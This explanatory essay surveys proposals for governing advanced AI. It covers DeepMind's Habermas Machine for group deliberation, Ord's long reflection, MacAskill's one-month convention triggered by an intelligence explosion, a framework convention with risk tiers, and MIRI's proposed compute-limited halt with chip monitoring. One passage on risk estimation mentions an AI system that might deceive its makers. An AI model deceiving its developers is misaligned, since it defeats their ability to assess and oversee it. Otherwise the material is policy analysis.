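Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to draft statements that a whole group might accept. Four or five people each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several statements, and another predicts how each person would rate them. The participants rank the best drafts and write criticisms. The system then revises its text, and the participants choose between the old winner and the new one. In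 a 2023 trial, each question took about 15 minutes, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

The developers' experiments, published in *Science* in 2024, involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's about 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over the 50 per cent expected by chance. Groups also ended less divided than they began. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) recounts that the system gave majority and minority opinions roughly their due weight at first, but gave the minority too much after members had added criticisms. The developers thought the machine's main promise was speed and scale rather than superhuman skill.

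These results come from one country and one language, and the groups had nothing to enforce. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) also cites a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. An assembly on AI that was run this way could therefore lose the critics it most needed to hear. The Swiss members took some pride in having deliberated without AI.

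The tool may also steer a group without anyone intending it to. It searches for wording that most members will approve, and vague wording is often the easiest to approve. A group divided over autonomous weapons might agree that humans should keep control. Diplomats in Geneva agreed to much the same, which did not settle whether a person must approve each target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises critics' objections that finding consensus is not the purpose of deliberation, and that such a system's training data and rules for combining opinions already contain political choices.

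Human facilitators also steer people, as the 2021 assembly showed, but dozens of facilitators make different mistakes, while one model may push thousands of groups in the same direction. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with a survey of 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any country. Organisers could reduce this danger by having several models draft separately, publishing every draft beside the members' original words, and letting members write their own statement if no draft is good enough.

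Some researchers want to automate the participants as well. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with an AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This might produce a fair compromise between the opinions people already hold. But if a representative changes its position because of a good argument, the person it represents has not heard that argument and may not accept the result.

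## Proposals for a long reflection and for a convention on advanced AI

Diplomats, scientists and citizens' assemblies have all had limited time to deliberate because technology kept advancing. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity give itself far more time. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security?* quotes. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then begin the long reflection, in which people work out what sort of future would be best. They would try to bring that future about only after the reflection.

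Ord puts safety first because he thinks the danger is high. In *The Precipice*, he estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, with a one in ten chance from AI alone, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*.

Ord has since explained what he had in mind, in a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026), an essay by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy. Ord wants philosophy, politics, religion and civil society to carry on much as they have for three thousand years, ideally for thousands more, before anyone builds superintelligence. No formal body would run the reflection. He rejects the charge, which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, that he would ban every new technology in the meantime. Only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, would wait, and people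 could take one of these early if they found that the risk was low.

### Whether anyone could keep the wait going

A thousand-year wait fails if anyone breaks it in any year. If the chance of that is one in a thousand each year, the wait has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the full thousand years. For a 90 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten thousand.

To keep the risk that low, a world authority or an alliance of the strongest states would need the power to monitor every laboratory and data centre that might build the banned technology, and its successors would have to keep monitoring them for longer than most states have existed. Setting up such a body might itself be irreversible, and it would have to happen before the reflection that was supposed to guide irreversible choices. If the body's leaders began to punish people for arguing that the wait should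 end, they would have locked in their own views, and nobody outside could remove them.

Ord concedes that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. He expects the traps that appear during the reflection to close slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. That seems plausible for a mistaken philosophy that spreads over generations, but less so for a government with automated police.

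Waiting also has drawbacks for people alive now. Ord calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its possible future. But a patient with an incurable disease might die during the wait when superintelligence could have found a cure. The reflection should answer how much that patient's life counts against the lives of people who may exist later, but deciding to begin the reflection already assumes an answer.

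### Whether more thought is enough

Dai doubts that humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. He thinks people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. He also thinks they care a great deal about status but seldom admit it, and that flattery and clever-sounding arguments easily mislead them. He therefore proposes a "long self-correction" in which people try to mend these faults before building very powerful AI, though he thinks it might fail.

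Ord endorses the self-correction and sees it as part of the long reflection, but he and Dai disagree about what should come first. Ord would first secure humanity against catastrophe, whereas Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until the correction is largely finished, because flawed people may go wrong early on or stop too soon out of overconfidence.

Both base their hope on the moral progress people have made over thousands of years, which Dai calls mysterious. One reader replied that there was little mystery, since machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, and that people still pay for cruelty to animals while claiming to oppose it. If prosperity explains most of the progress, centuries of argument in a poorer or more frightened world might not produce any.

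Another commenter pointed out that the conclusions of a long reflection could depend on the path it takes. Someone who reads world history before philosophy may understand the philosophy differently, and two slightly different reflections could end in fierce disagreement. This is a good reason to have several societies reflect separately, but also a reason to doubt that they would ever agree on when they had finished.

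### A society that can still steer

MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim than the long reflection. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. Just as a lost traveller can climb a hill to look for the road without knowing where it is, MacAskill thinks people can work out what would put a society in a good position without knowing where it should end up. The long reflection would be one version of this state.

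He contrasts the idea with utopianism and with solving only the most urgent problem of the day. Utopians choose an end state for society that their descendants usually find appalling. People who solve only the most urgent problem avoid that mistake, but have no way to choose between, for example, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

His provisional list of what such a society would need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. The society would also keep many futures open, arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

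The last item is hard to reconcile with keeping many futures open. A constitution that protects free debate against a would-be dictator also makes its own mistakes harder for reformers to correct. Democracies usually deal with this by making some rules hard but not impossible to change, though it is difficult to say how hard they should be to change. MacAskill's essay leaves that question to later work and doesn't settle who would judge which arguments were better.

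### A month to write the rules

MacAskill's most concrete suggestion is a convention to govern the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research. He published it on 26 January 2026, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. He presented it as work in progress from a line of research he did not plan to continue.

Under the plan, a panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed a threshold, using tests of AI ability, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month from that moment and to hold a convention during that time. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause, and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing American models.

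The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules or none. MacAskill's examples include:

- limits on further AI development, spending on safety, and who may have superintelligence
- claims to newly valuable resources in the oceans and in space
- new weapons of mass destruction and other highly disruptive technologies
- ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and to give people economic power once nobody needs their labour
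- the rights of digital beings, if AI systems turn out to have feelings

Other countries could contribute to the discussion, but the United States would probably still make the decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, and says Americans wrote almost all of its charter. He would consider giving other countries more power, but thinks the United States would be much less likely to agree to that.

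His main reason for choosing a single moment is political. AI progress is gradual, so a president never has to act in any particular week, but would have to once an announced threshold was reached. By then experts would know more about what was coming, and AI could help with the drafting, as it already does in some experiments with citizens. Think-tanks could also prepare, knowing the date would come. If a month proved too short, the delegates could extend it.

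### What the pause would cost

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open models, including many strong Chinese ones, trail the best closed models by four months. A rival four months behind the United States would close a quarter of the gap if it kept working during a one-month American pause, but none of it if it paused too.

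The pause would also delay progress. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 per cent a month (2^¼ ≈ 1.19). Skipping a month would postpone that growth, not prevent it, because each later model would arrive a month late.

MacAskill gives several reasons why an American government might accept a month's pause. It would make other countries less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack. Leaders may also be uneasy about a change that could remove them from power. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could push its rivals to strike first. For a government that believes this, the danger would outweigh a month's delay.

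The other side's incentives are a bigger problem. A country that refuses to pause gains a month on the leader, while one that pauses gets a seat at a convention where somebody else decides. Governments have less reason to stop work when their delegates have less say, so the limit on delegates' power that makes the plan acceptable to the United States also makes it less attractive to China. China might agree to pause for a month in return for a vote on a few subjects, such as space resources, which would leave the United States in charge of the rest.

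Enforcement is harder still. MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would be worthless because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that it might choose to follow them anyway, which is possible but gives a rival little to rely on. More convincingly, he suggests that the convention could build in guarantees, for example by moving further AI development into an international collaboration. But these guarantees would have to be in place before the American lead became decisive, so the United States would have to hand over some control while it was still ahead. The 1946 plan for atomic energy proposed a similar step, which the American government was reluctant to take.

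### What a convention can settle in a month

The delegates who wrote the American constitution met in Philadelphia from 25 May to 17 September 1787, just under four months. They had a draft within days because Virginia's delegation had prepared one, but they still spent weeks on how to balance large states against small ones. The San Francisco conference, which completed the UN Charter, took two months in 1945. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had negotiated most of the draft the year before, and the great powers had agreed on their veto in February 1945. Smaller countries objected to the veto at length but could not remove it.

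MacAskill's convention would last about a month, half as long as the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter, and would need to produce several treaties. His list has about ten subjects, which leaves about three days for each. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent thirty days on autonomous weapons alone without producing a treaty.

He recognises that delegates often do most of the drafting of a constitution before they meet, and expects the convention to encourage such early work. This makes a month-long convention more plausible, but governments would have to settle most of the text in the years beforehand and leave to the convention only the choices that depend on how AI had turned out. If they have not done so by the time the panel declares the threshold crossed, a month will probably produce only general principles.

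Ratification would take longer than the meeting. Nine states had to approve the American constitution before it took effect, and the ninth did so nine months after the delegates signed it. Research would resume when the month ended, unless the delegates extended the pause. Chan and colleagues calculate one scenario in which AI has taken over all AI research. The quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. On those figures, after nine months of ratification, software would be about five times as good as at the start and improving nearly twice as fast. A treaty with fixed limits could be out of date before it came into force. The delegates could avoid this by agreeing that the limits apply provisionally from the day they sign.

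MacAskill concedes that his plan suits only a "medium-speed" explosion, which takes months or a few years, and that it needs a leader more than a month ahead. He thinks this speed is the most likely. Delegates would arrive too late if everything happened within days, and ordinary diplomacy might be enough if it took decades.

### Who could declare the start

The debate in 2026 offers some evidence of how an expert panel might behave. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 people from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, agreed that AI had not yet made research productive enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems were probably getting close. They also wrote that defining precisely when such an explosion starts was "tricky" and a task for future research.

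Their central question is whether better AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. They express this balance as a number, *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research, and if it is above 1, each improvement arrives sooner than the last until another limit slows progress. Estimates for three branches of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips.

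Experiments also need computing power. If they have to grow as fast as the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they have to, so two honest experts could read the same figures and disagree about whether an explosion is possible.

The companies hold the best evidence. Anthropic reported that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A panel would have to decide whether such figures were comparable between companies and fairly counted. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard, independently audited reports on how much of the research AI does and how quickly software is improving. Without these, a panel would depend on figures from firms that it might decide to shut down for a month.

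However, a panel would only need to judge whether an explosion was likely enough to justify the pause, not prove that one had begun. If missing the start would do twenty times as much harm as a needless pause, the panel should call the convention once it thinks the probability that an explosion has begun is above one in 21, or about 5 per cent. Experts who cannot agree on *r* might still agree on whether the probability is above that threshold.

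The panel's members would hesitate to call for a pause, because a false alarm would make governments less willing to stop a second time. They would also find it harder to agree than the 22 did, because the 22 chose to work together and their statement bound no one. A panel with power over the American AI industry would attract lobbying over its members and definitions. It should publish its reasons and decide by majority vote, so that a single member could not delay the pause until it was useless.

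### A framework with protocols

MacAskill thinks the best alternative to his plan is to write substantive rules as soon as possible. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think-tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation, had already proposed a way to do that. The treaty would first set out shared aims and principles and establish a regular conference of its members. Governments would add separate protocols with specific duties as they became ready.

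Villalobos and Maas (2024) explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that framework conventions work in two steps: members first accept loosely defined obligations, then specify them in protocols. This approach has had mixed results. Governments signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals that damage it. They took five years to add the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention, and the United States never ratified it. A small number of companies made the ozone-damaging chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, but they have no substitute to sell if governments forbid their main product.

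Cass-Beggs and colleagues would begin with a protocol on safety. It would sort AI systems by how much risk they pose to the public worldwide:

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist |

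This separates a question for politicians, how much risk to accept, from a question for scientists, how much risk a system poses. Nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can help estimate that chance by studying how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has an equivalent method for an AI system that might deceive its makers, so governments could agree on an acceptable level of risk and still disagree about how much risk a system poses.

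The framework could also include a protocol on global reflection about human-level and possibly sentient AI. This would be far more modest than the thousands of years of reflection Ord describes, but it would give governments a standing forum to discuss such questions, and they could begin without waiting for a panel to declare anything.

### A halt, and how to check it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want the halt to be worldwide because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese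 company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they think another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The proposed agreement would set limits based on the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10²² calculations, would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could not train models above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would keep new models below a level that companies had already passed. People could keep using existing models.

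To check this, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and factories would account for new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the upper one, so a cheat would need a much larger hidden stock.

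A limit on the calculations used to train a model weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as many calculations each year to reach a given ability. After two years, a model trained at the legal maximum would match one that had previously needed nine times as many calculations, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. After several more years, ordinary home computers might be enough, and they do not want anyone to monitor those. So they would also ban research into better methods. Perhaps at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors could interview them.

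This ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. It is also the hardest to verify, because two researchers can work out an idea at home, whereas chips need buildings and electricity. But without the ban the other limits would gradually stop working, so governments that reject it should expect a halt to gain them only a few years.

The inspectors would start by finding out whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, which would be allowed. The second problem is that once AI systems do the research, a company makes progress by running them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would then need more invasive controls, and they meant their proposed halt to begin before AI systems reached that stage. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, AI systems are already close to it.

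MacAskill's one-month pause has the same weakness. Inspectors could not find the world's chips and learn to interpret their activity in thirty days, and a company could keep its research agents running while claiming the computing was for customers. Even for a short pause, governments would need inspectors, chip records and access to company logs in place beforehand. They could test these arrangements by verifying a voluntary halt of a few days.

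| | MacAskill's convention | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | An expert panel declares the threshold crossed | As soon as governments agree | As soon as governments agree, in stages |
| What stops | Frontier development, for a month | Systems of unacceptable risk | Large training runs and research into better methods, perhaps for decades |
| Who decides | Probably the United States | A council of member states | A council that begins with the United States and China |

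A council of two governments could act faster than a forum of 128. But the council itself could make waiting dangerous, because it would control the most important technology in the world, keep records on researchers, and decide when the emergency was over. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt foreign projects by other means.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates openings for authoritarian rule, but they consider the alternative worse because, if a company succeeded in controlling superintelligence, fewer than a dozen people might hold that power. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. An expiry date would also help. If the halt ended every few years unless the council and the members' parliaments renewed it, the officials running it would have to keep justifying it, but a single parliament could end it by refusing to renew.

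### Calls for a slower pace

People inside the companies have also begun to ask for ways to slow down. The 22 people who wrote the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked governments to develop means to "pace and constrain" automated AI research, such as limits on how far a system's abilities may increase within a given time, or the ability to pause particular research in data centres. They also want tools for checking compliance with an international agreement to be ready before one is needed.

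This proposal asks for a way to slow AI development, not to halt it. It is narrower than a public statement of late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it was safe. As with genome editing, nobody has the job of deciding when those conditions have been met.

A company executive who asks for regulation may want to hold back competitors, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one. But an executive who feared the technology would also have good reason to want a rule that covered everyone, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to others.

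Neither of the two governments that matter most has adopted a threshold or promised a pause. Their talks with each other showed that both want to keep advancing.

MacAskill suggests that researchers could supply the pressure themselves by forming a union whose members would agree to keep working past the threshold only if the United States kept to the plan. Unlike the biologists who paused in 1974, AI researchers would be refusing some of the best-paid work in the world. Their employers might also need them much less by the time of the threshold, because AI would be doing their jobs, so any strike should come early.

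### Leaving the decisions to AI

Some people think a long human reflection is unnecessary because an AI system that shared human values and reasoned better than any philosopher could reflect quickly, then either advise people or decide for them. One advantage is speed. Many decisions in an intelligence explosion might be too urgent for a convention, and without a careful AI system, a tired minister might have to make them in an hour. An AI system could also examine far more objections than a committee.

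Ord replies that people would first have to survive building such a system. He would rather avoid that risk and develop narrower tools, such as programs that check proofs. MacAskill is less committed to waiting, but he argued with Fin Moorhouse in 2025 that people cannot always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI. Some decisions, such as who controls the first very capable systems, have to be made before any AI can be trusted to make them.

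He also worries about who would shape AI's judgement. He described to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, a situation in which AI decision makers with wide discretion run more and more of society. A handful of companies and a few people within them now determine how AI uses that discretion. Governments that handed their hardest questions to AI would therefore be handing them to those people, even if no one intended it.

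Dai's criticism would apply even if the companies behaved well. People who fall for flattery and plausible philosophy are poor judges of whether an AI is improving their values or only changing them. One commenter on his essay added that moral progress has come from many people with different blind spots correcting one another, which would happen less if a few similar systems did most of society's thinking.

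People can delegate decisions to AI more safely when they can check the answer or reverse the decision. A mathematician can check a machine's proof. A government that lets AI set electricity prices can take the task back if the results are bad. It could not count on doing so after giving AI systems command of the army, or a permanent right to divide up the resources of space, because a mistake might remove the people who would have corrected it.
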